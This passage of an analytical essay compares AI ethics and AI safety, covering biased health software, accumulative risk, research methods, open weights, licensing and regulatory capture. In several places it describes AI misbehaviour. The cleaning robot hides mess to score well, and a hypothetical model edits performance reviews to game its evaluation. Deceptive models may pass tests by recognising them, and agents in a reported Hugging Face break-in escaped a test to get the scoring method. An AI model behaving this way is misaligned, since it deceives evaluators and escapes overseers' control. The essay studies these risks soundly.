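Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near" on one and "far" on another, as when biased lending today leaves the next generation poorer. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases because they fit neither label. The labels also lead people to attack positions that nobody holds. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon.

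People who see one problem usually argue that present harms and catastrophes have the same technical causes, that both come from concentrated power, or that smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software covers 70 million patients a year, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study.

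The health systems wanted to find people who were going to get sick, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The patients with the highest scores got the extra help. The cost predictions were accurate, but because Black patients have less access to care, the system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

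Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise this to 46.5%. Out of every 1,000 places, Black patients would get 465 instead of 177, so the bias excluded about 62% of the Black patients who should have had a place.

The cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose reward depends on seeing no mess, goes wrong in a similar way:

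| Step | Health-care software | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Help for the sickest patients | A clean room |
| What the system optimises | Accurate predictions of cost | Seeing no mess |
| Why that seems reasonable | Sicker people usually cost more | Clean rooms usually show no mess |
| Where it fails | Equally sick Black patients cost less | Hidden mess doesn't count |
| What happens | Sick Black patients miss out on help | The robot covers the mess up |
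| What the owner sees | Accurate predictions | A perfect score |

Both fields describe this failure in similar terms. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that using convenient stand-ins for what people want to measure can cause bias in many contexts. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a statement by Yudkowsky's institute that an AI system whose objectives don't fully capture ours will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want".

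The comparison is weakest on the row about where each system fails. The health-care software passed on a gap between cost and illness that already existed, while the robot creates a gap between what it sees and what is there by hiding the mess. Software that predicted cost more accurately would probably be about as biased, but a more capable robot would find better hiding places. AI safety researchers expect the robot's kind of failure to become more dangerous as systems improve, and the health-care case can't show whether they are right. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, since METR's investigators thought OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to get the scoring method.

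### The same companies under the same pressure

The argument from power is that a few companies decide how fast to build AI and how carefully to test it. If a company can sell a product without checking whether it fails Black patients, it can probably also skip checking whether a product escapes its controls. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that seven American technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that companies have a financial reason to resist some regulation, while governments compete to develop AI.

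Cuts to ethics and safety teams at companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI fit this argument. The two fields explain corporate power differently, but both have lost staff to commercial pressure.

Concentrated power doesn't explain every harm, though. The company behind COMPAS was not a technology giant, and a county government chose to use its scores. A small group of criminals might also cause a catastrophe with a model that anyone can download. Breaking up the largest companies could make that more likely if it left more developers competing to release powerful models.

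### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

The most ambitious argument for continuity is that present harms could themselves become an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the term "decisive" risk for the familiar danger of an abrupt, large-scale event in which a superintelligent machine kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the paperclip story, the machine acquires computers, which make it better at acquiring more. Its influence spreads through connected economies and infrastructure, and nothing is strong enough to counter it.

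"Accumulative" risk comes from many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Her causal pathway has five steps:

1. Different AI systems cause limited disruptions, such as disinformation or job losses.
2. Each disruption spreads through the parts of society that depend on the affected one.
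3. The disruptions meet and make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself.
5. A triggering event causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust, and criminals hack into people's homes through their refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Countries are too divided and too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

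One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic does show that a crisis can spread fast, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

Present harms also play very unequal roles in the scenario. It includes discriminatory profiling, but the collapse comes from blackouts, market crashes and disinformation, and would probably happen much the same way if the profiling were fair. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. The triggering event is also a simultaneous attack on three continents' power supplies, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. She presents the story as a thought experiment, gives no probability for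 it, and recommends computer simulations to test the idea.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well partly because they can't function without people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs security forces, who might refuse an order.

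If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public. People might stay rich and keep holding elections for a long time while losing influence over anything important. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

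This could happen even if every AI system followed its owner's instructions. The paper is about existential risk, but much of it concerns workers' bargaining power, surveillance and democratic accountability, which are familiar subjects in AI ethics.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse. He writes that society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed its course. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

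Still, companies don't always win such fights, and neither paper gives much reason to think they would win this one everywhere. The employees' petition of July 2026 and the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation suggest at least some people will resist. But resistance might fail or turn violent, so Jedlička's objection makes the outcome harder to predict without making it safe.

### Should "AI safety" mean both?

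Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to settle the question partly by definition. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. That covers studies of both biased hiring and deceptive machines. They contrast it with the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly or entirely to catastrophic harm from future systems.

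They find that people often state the first definition but work with the second. Wikipedia, for instance, defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The definition matters because it influences what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. If a government asks "AI safety experts" for advice and the term excludes people who study bias, officials may never get the knowledge they need from those people.

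Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains what typical research in a field has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. They conclude that the Safety Conception does better, and that projects should compete on their merits regardless of the kind of harm they address. That is a sensible rule for a funder or a government, but giving present harms and catastrophic risks the same name doesn't make them one problem, just as malaria and broken legs are separate problems even though medicine covers both.

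Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also leaves out some of AI ethics. They accept that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom AI has already harmed. When Gebru and her colleagues demanded a say for gig workers and artists, they were partly asking who has the right to decide, and that question would remain even if the companies decided well.

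### The case for two problems

Problems with the same cause may need different remedies. Cars cause both crashes and smog, but seat belts don't reduce smog. The obvious fix for the health-care software is to have it predict illness instead of cost, and researchers can check the result against medical records. An AI system that hides its aims might pass every such check, so its owners would need a way to examine its internal workings.

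Some methods carry over from one problem to the other. Kasirzadeh notes that work on interpretable models for social risks developed into the kind of interpretability research that safety researchers now apply to existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, the reproducibility of results and weak governance. But they also found a thematic divide, with ethics researchers concentrating on injustice and tangible harm while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

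Even Kasirzadeh, who wants to unify the study of social and existential risks, thinks they need different kinds of regulation. For decisive risk she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated plans for emergencies. For accumulative risk she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work against gradual loss of control would have to happen "downstream", by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, neither of which a laboratory can do by changing its model.

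A safeguard against one danger can also make another worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments respond to mass unemployment by distributing the profits from AI, citizens will become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. This is a prediction, since no government yet relies on AI profits.

Surveillance is a documented case in which guarding against serious threats conflicts with preventing present harms. Governments defend spyware as a way to catch terrorists and other serious criminals, but Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. These tools weren't introduced to control AI, but stopping someone from using AI to make a biological weapon could require close monitoring of what people ask AI systems. A government could turn that monitoring against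 its critics in the same way. Privacy rules and independent courts can reduce this conflict but may also make it harder to catch a real attacker in time.

The strongest reason to treat the problems separately is that sudden loss of control may have no real counterpart among present harms. When software turns out to be biased, researchers can study what happened and propose a repair, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If a machine permanently took control, nobody would get a second attempt, so a long record of repairing biased software would be little evidence of whether people could prevent a takeover. The nearest counterpart so far is the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers can learn from it how agents escape from a test and work together, but probably not how a machine would behave if it were trying to stay in control permanently.

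## What does each field count as evidence?

AI ethics researchers mostly collect evidence about systems in use and the people they affect. AI safety researchers rely more on laboratory tests and forecasts, because they can't wait for an AI takeover to happen before studying the risk.

Take an imaginary chatbot that interviews job applicants by text and passes the best ones on to a recruiter. Researchers could study it in at least four ways:

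| Study | What it measures | On whom | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit (ethics) | Pass rates | Equally qualified fictional applicants | One group passes less often |
| Study with affected people (ethics) | What the interview was like | Real applicants and recruiters | A harm nobody had thought to measure |
| Laboratory test (safety) | Dangerous abilities or tendencies | The model, in a simulated company | Misconduct, even if it is rare |
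| Forecast (safety) | What such systems will do later | Past models and a panel of forecasters | A date or a probability |

### The audit and the interviews

An auditor first chooses which groups to compare and what fairness means, and the COMPAS dispute showed how much the result depends on that choice. She then writes equally strong applications, assigns the names at random, submits them and counts how many pass. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applications with typically white names pass, and 220 of 1,000 with typically Black names. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error just under 4, so chance is a poor explanation. The company could still object that names also suggest social class, but anyone with access to the chatbot can repeat the test. *Gender Shades* followed a similar plan with photographs of politicians.

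Auditors find only what they think to look for, which is one reason to talk to the applicants. Researchers recruit people the chatbot has interviewed, ask them open questions and sort the answers into themes. In a participatory study, the applicants also help decide what to ask. Applicants might reveal that the chatbot ends the interview after two minutes of silence, which shuts out people who type slowly because of a disability.

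Small samples are good enough for finding out that a problem exists. If a problem affects one applicant in ten, a random sample of ten applicants has a 65% chance of including at least one affected person, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance. But 20 interviews are too few to estimate with any precision how common the problem is, and people who volunteer to be interviewed may differ from those who don't.

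### The laboratory test and the forecast

A safety researcher would want to know what the model behind the chatbot might do if it had a reason to misbehave. She builds a simulated company, gives the model access to email and personnel files, and adds a temptation. For example, the model learns that the company will judge it by how well its hires perform, and that it can edit their performance reviews. She runs the scenario many times and reads the records. If the model edits the reviews in even 12 runs out of 1,000, she counts that as a finding. Critics will ask whether the scenario pushed the model into doing so.

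A clean result is harder to interpret. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures if the chatbot interviewed a million people. The researcher would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million, and she would still be assuming that the simulation resembles the real company.

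Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research shows what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system won't do, even under pressure. Navaie cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics from which to derive a target. A deceptive model might also behave well because it recognises the test, in which case a pass could itself be a bad sign.

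Forecasts usually combine a trend with expert judgement. Suppose the best hiring software completes half of the tasks that take a recruiter five hours, and that this task length doubles every four months. After five doublings, or 20 months, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of work. If each doubling took seven months, it would reach 160 hours in almost three years.

The forecaster can't read off a graph whether companies would let such software hire people without human approval, so she asks a panel for probabilities and takes the median. Sometimes the panel argues first, as the 22 sceptical and concerned participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Nobody can fully check the forecast until its date arrives, and even then a single probability can be hard to judge, because an event given a 10% chance may happen without proving the forecast wrong.

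### Who trusts which method?

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety, AI ethics and neighbouring fields, and interviewed 17 of them. Participants rated how useful various methods would be against four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Some methods involved human subjects, such as testing a remedy with users, and others didn't, such as building an automated benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks).

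The survey sorted people by discipline, not by camp, so "technical" is only a rough match for AI safety. These are the rating advantages for human-subject methods that the study's statistical model implies when its separate effects are added up:

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and current, such as biased decisions | 0.74 points | 0.42 points |
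| Severe and distant, such as extinction | 0.41 points | 0.09 points |

Technical researchers apparently saw almost no advantage in using human-subject methods to study extinction, which is understandable because extinction can't be studied by experiment. But they preferred those methods for studying biased decisions.

Cost explains some of the difference between what researchers value and what they do. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant, while another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier. However, the people sampled may favor human research more than usual, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that includes both fields, and people who already did such work were probably more willing to be interviewed.

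The interviewees also disagreed about how much weight to give lived experience and formal models. A technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher said you can learn a lot from ten people if you ask the right questions. Ten people's accounts can establish that a harm exists. A formal model can show what follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check them.

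Developers of explainable AI built tools to explain a model's decisions because they assumed explanations would help people work with it. Later experiments, which Bo and colleagues cite, found that explanations could make people rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

### How AI safety produces its knowledge

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It analyses the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that these activities all help to develop and spread the community's ideas, and that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

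Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds forums where people debate the future of AI, and chooses a career in reducing its risks. She takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers on the same forums. She notices only then how much one community has influenced both her life and the wider debate.

Ahmed and her co-authors began their study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into the field. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview, she said that his fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research, and that the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. In the same interview, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that published the study, said that nonprofits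 linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He asked how many other views might be heard without that money.

Close ties and shared beliefs don't make the beliefs false. Cancer researchers also have fellowships and prizes, and they influence policy. The test is whether a community can find its own mistakes, and a comparison with AI ethics would help to judge that. Ahmed and her co-authors don't make one because they chose to describe only the safety community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that assessing the institutions and incentives on both sides would take anthropological and sociological fieldwork, which was outside the scope of their study.

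### Peer review or fast posting?

AI safety researchers often post their work online without waiting for a journal or conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and one major conference had to condemn those who passed the job to ChatGPT.

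The forums have their own checks. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators on LessWrong read every newcomer's first contribution, and readers vote on posts and comments. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

This kind of checking is fast, but the people who do it tend to share the author's assumptions. Researchers in language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also quotes critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare this work to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago and warn that researchers worried about rogue AI may read too much into what a model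 does. These critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it.

Some people in AI safety agree with parts of this criticism. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, safety researchers said their community's mistakes included insularity and too much theoretical argument.

Peer review wouldn't solve the whole problem, because reviewers rarely repeat an experiment. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers himself, and he is proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem.

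AI ethics researchers also complain about peer review. Jenna Burrell, Metcalf's co-editor, told Hendrix that their special issue gathered papers about power that had been hard to get published. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often told the contributors not to name power or had found their papers too negative about the community. For the special issue, the contributors reviewed one another's papers. That may have been fairer to them, but it has the same weakness as a forum where like-minded people vet each other's work.

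### Two crashes, a film contest and a cancer adviser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, the most direct challenge from the ethics side to AI safety's methods, Raji and Dobbe (2024) use AI safety's own vocabulary. They take three of the problems from the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot and look for them in real failures.

Safe exploration means learning without doing damage. In two fatal car crashes, people failed to use the safeguards they had. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software hadn't identified her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber had a system that let managers check on operators, but they rarely used it, and the official investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automatic steering at any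 time but relied on it too much.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private records, and some subscribers sued. The cleaning robot's objective didn't account for vases, but a company may know whom its product could hurt and still go ahead because it gets the benefits while others bear the harm.

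Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking it takes a lot of time or money, is IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to advise doctors. Privacy laws kept Watson away from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer drug from 2018 that changed treatment guidelines after trials in 55 patients, too few for Watson to change its recommendations. They write that the programme shut down "as a result", but the article they cite for the shutdown is from 2017, so the drug can't have been the reason.

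Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should develop safety measures from real cases and pay more attention to engineering practice and to everyone the system affects. Three hand-picked problems can't show how often organisations are to blame, and all of the cases predate today's language models. The two crashes are still strong evidence that a technically sound safeguard can fail because of the people around it, which a laboratory test of the model alone would miss.

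### Documented and anticipated harm

We can't learn much from past failures about a disaster that would be the first of its kind, which is the best argument for accepting some anticipatory evidence. AI ethics uses such evidence too. "Stochastic Parrots" asked developers to weigh the harms of a language model before building it, and a sensible company would audit its hiring chatbot before using it in real interviews.

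The record of documented harm is also incomplete. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced a public database of AI failures so that developers could learn from them, as other industries learn from accidents. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* drew its categories of failure from 283 cases in a similar collection of more than 800, which journalism professionals had helped to compile. Such collections can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because they don't count the systems that worked. They also miss harm that goes unreported, for example because a rejected applicant seldom learns why the chatbot turned her down.

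Researchers need some observations to tell good warnings about future harm from bad ones. Models misbehaving in laboratory tests provide some evidence, but it is weak if the researcher designed the temptation. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because it happened outside the laboratory. Safety researchers could investigate it much as the official investigators studied the car crashes.

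### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Researchers in both fields now doubt many of their own tests. In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all raised the question of "construct validity", which is whether a test measures the thing it is named after. One technical researcher in industry complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat the number as "the metric for goodness".

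Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports that in May 2022 Google's language model LaMDA gave divergent answers to questions about family that meant nearly the same thing but used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". If a small change in wording can change the answer, one score is weak evidence of a model's values. Newer models may be more consistent, but an evaluator can't assume that without testing it. Johnson recommends asking questions in many ways and reporting the whole range of answers.

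The hiring chatbot could pass tests from both fields and still behave badly. It might score well on a fairness benchmark made of questions about stereotypes but cut off applicants who type slowly. It might also answer every question about honesty correctly, then edit the performance reviews when it had the chance.

Adding human subjects doesn't automatically fix this. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that existing trials of how people work with AI were "really methodologically poorly designed", and another interviewee questioned how such studies measure trust. If applicants are asked whether they trust the chatbot, for example, their answers may only reflect how polite it was.

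## How do the camps differ on power and politics?

People can agree about what happened in an incident and still disagree about who or what to blame. In an interview about the attack on Hugging Face, broadcast in September 2026, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, blamed OpenAI (CNN, 2026). She said the company had trained its agents to break into computer systems, then gave them an impossible task and ran them in an insecure environment without watching what they did. She completely disagreed with a comment the interviewer read her from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who felt the incident was "more than 50 percent of the way" to a full AI takeover.

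The two camps differ on where the danger comes from. Many people in AI ethics think it comes from companies, governments and privileged groups using AI to extend the power they already have. Many people in AI safety think it comes from developers losing control of the technology, which may advance faster than they can manage while competition keeps them from stopping.

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for AI Now, gives a detailed version of the argument from power. Around 2012 it became clear that AI improved greatly with more data and computing power. A few technology giants already had both, so they gained the most and came to steer the research. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on bigger companies for cloud computing, and in 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Banks, employers and immigration authorities use AI on people who can't refuse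 it. The argument doesn't depend on the technology working well, since a faulty benefits system still gives the agency that runs it power over claimants.

The argument from loss of control depends on competition. Suppose two companies believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if both race, 6% if only one does and 2% if neither does. Whatever its rival does, a company that stops lowers the risk by four percentage points and probably loses its market. If both companies care more about the market, both keep going and the risk stays at 10%, although they would rather stop together. Someone who distrusts the companies would answer that they chose to enter the race and could support a law to end it.

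Khlaaf and Cotra may both be partly right about Hugging Face. Khlaaf compared the attack to Chernobyl, where a nuclear reaction got out of control although nobody thinks the reactor was superintelligent. The comparison is a good reason not to attribute human motives to the agents, but Chernobyl was still a loss of control. Khlaaf also points out that OpenAI admitted basic monitoring would easily have caught the agents. Cotra is worried about what comes next, and we can't infer from carelessness in July whether careful engineers could contain more capable systems.

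Khlaaf's objection to METR's evidence is harder to answer. She said its investigators saw the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, which makes their conclusions about the agents' aims less certain. Gebru's complaint that the pause letter's language shifts responsibility from companies to machines applies here too. *Warnings Ignored*, a newsletter profile, quotes her as saying "we are asking the machine to be ethical".

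### Should companies publish their models?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, study it or change it. Meta and several Chinese companies have published the weights of some of their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their best models secret.

Open release appeals to people who worry about concentrated power, because universities, small companies and critics can use a model without asking its owner. Richards and colleagues therefore feared that limits on open release would hinder transparency and protect monopolies. People who worry about loss of control consider open release reckless, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

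But open weights may not spread power very far. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Brennan and colleagues explain that cheaper models help whoever has the data centres, the apps and the customers. A start-up can download a model for free but may still have to rent computers from Amazon. Governments benefit too. In November 2024 Meta said it would make its Llama models available to the US government for national security work.

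People concerned about present harms don't always favour openness either. An open image generator can produce sexual deepfakes of real women, and its developer can't switch it off.

### Should advanced developers need a licence?

Under a licensing system, a company would need government permission to build or sell the most capable models, and a regulator could refuse or withdraw that permission. Licensing would help with the race because it would bind every company in the country at once, though not foreign ones.

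Critics of corporate power worry that a licence would protect the leading companies from competition. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Exempting smaller models would spare most start-ups, but not one training large models to compete with OpenAI.

Khlaaf wants mandatory audits modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company couldn't choose its auditor or decide what the auditor saw, and the company and auditor couldn't depend on similar funding. Auditors would examine the company's practices as well as its models. She contrasts this with the voluntary arrangement under which METR investigated OpenAI.

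She also said she had never seen an AI company or "AI safety lab" propose regulation as strict as that for nuclear power. This is unfair if she meant AI safety as a whole, because the pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Her own proposal is also close to what many safety advocates want, because nuclear power stations need a licence to operate and nuclear-style rules for AI would presumably require one too.

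The harder question is who would write the standards. Brennan and colleagues complain that Anthropic and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, helped set safety standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. Someone who fears a loss of control might accept this because the companies know their models best, but someone who fears corporate power would probably see a conflict of interest in companies helping to set the standards for judging their own work.

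### Is AI a matter of national security?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called AI the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", according to *Warnings Ignored*. People who fear a catastrophe have good reasons to involve security agencies, which can protect models from theft and know more than most companies about biological and nuclear weapons.

Safety advocates who use the language of national security to win politicians' attention may intensify the race they want to stop. If AI determines which country is strongest, slowing down looks dangerous too. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about the Trump administration, which can oppose any slowing of American AI as a strategic danger.

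Gebru told CNN in late 2026 that presenting AI mainly as a security issue doesn't help society, according to the news site Fakti.bg. In her view, talk of geopolitical rivalry and future autonomous machines draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and corporate power, and it can remove decisions about AI from public debate. She wants citizens to help decide what companies build, who is accountable for it and what limits apply.

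Some evidence supports her view. Brennan and colleagues write that the supposed race with China was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. None of these measures would have stopped the army from buying AI. OpenAI has also argued that national security requires letting companies train AI on copyrighted work.

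Companies don't always gain from the security argument, though. Limits on exporting advanced chips have shut Nvidia out of a huge market. Brennan and colleagues also blame warnings of extinction for encouraging the idea of an arms race, but they trace the industry's use of that idea to the mid-2010s, so the 2023 warnings can't have started it.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat a manipulation that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular technology. It cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three in four Americans thought AI companies weren't doing enough to keep their products from causing serious harm. The poll shows why the industry might want an excuse, but it doesn't show that the rivalry is invented.

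Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 involved both fears. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human oversight. In response, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and reportedly used its AI in strikes on Iran a day later, according to WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026). Amodei supports military AI for defence against countries such as China and Russia. But he argued that current systems were far too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that an army of drones could leave no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Unreliability is a common complaint in AI ethics, and surveillance is one of the field's main subjects. The dispute also showed how little control a company may have over its technology once a government considers that technology essential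 to defence.

### Are the warnings a form of regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. Critics have accused AI companies of this since 2023, and Gebru repeated the charge in October 2026 after winning the Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She thinks they are lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws.

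Critics of licensing suspect that companies want strict rules that keep out smaller rivals, while Gebru suspects that they want weak rules or none.

There is fairly strong evidence against the theory that AI companies frightened politicians into writing strict rules for the companies' benefit. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but Brennan and colleagues note that he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might". Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain.

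Gebru's theory fits better. Most of the safety measures that followed the warnings were voluntary, and companies helped design them. Brennan and colleagues also describe a later California bill, SB 813, that would have let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence if sued for harm. They suggest that concern about existential risk brought governments closer to the industry. Officials who fear an unfamiliar technology will naturally turn to the people who build it, so this could happen without a plot.

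PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) takes its title from computer scientist Cal Newport's term for AI executives stoking fear of their own technology. Companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation without claiming that their products could kill everyone, so AI companies' lobbying alone doesn't show the purpose of their executives' warnings. Internal documents linking the warnings to a lobbying plan would be much better evidence than the tone of an executive's interviews.

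The warnings have costs for the companies too. After Coxon's resignation, Big Technology expected the warnings to hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. Anthropic's sale still went ahead, as the blogger Zvi noted that day in *AI #195*, and it set a record, although investors might have paid more without the warnings.

The warnings have also produced few rules. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* reports that the panic of late 2026 led to little legislation because lawmakers feared falling behind China. That outcome counts against the theory that companies wanted strict rules, but it is consistent with their wanting none.

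Other critics object to AI safety's roots in effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for these two and five related movements, including transhumanism and rationalism, and trace the movements' ideas to eugenics. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* records a discussion between them. Their political complaint is that a small, wealthy group claims to speak for all future people while neglecting those alive today. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an oversimplification to say that everyone in AI safety is strongly committed to longtermism. Concern for people alive today can also justify preventing a catastrophe, and an idea's origins don't make it false. The critique is more convincing as a reason to ask why one movement's donors should pay for so much of the research and advice that governments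 rely on.

### What if a small group used AI to seize power?

In 2025 the two camps came closer on power. AI Now's report was mostly about company power, and the people who contributed or gave feedback included Gebru, Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute. Two months earlier, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), writing from the safety side, had warned in *AI-enabled coups* that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

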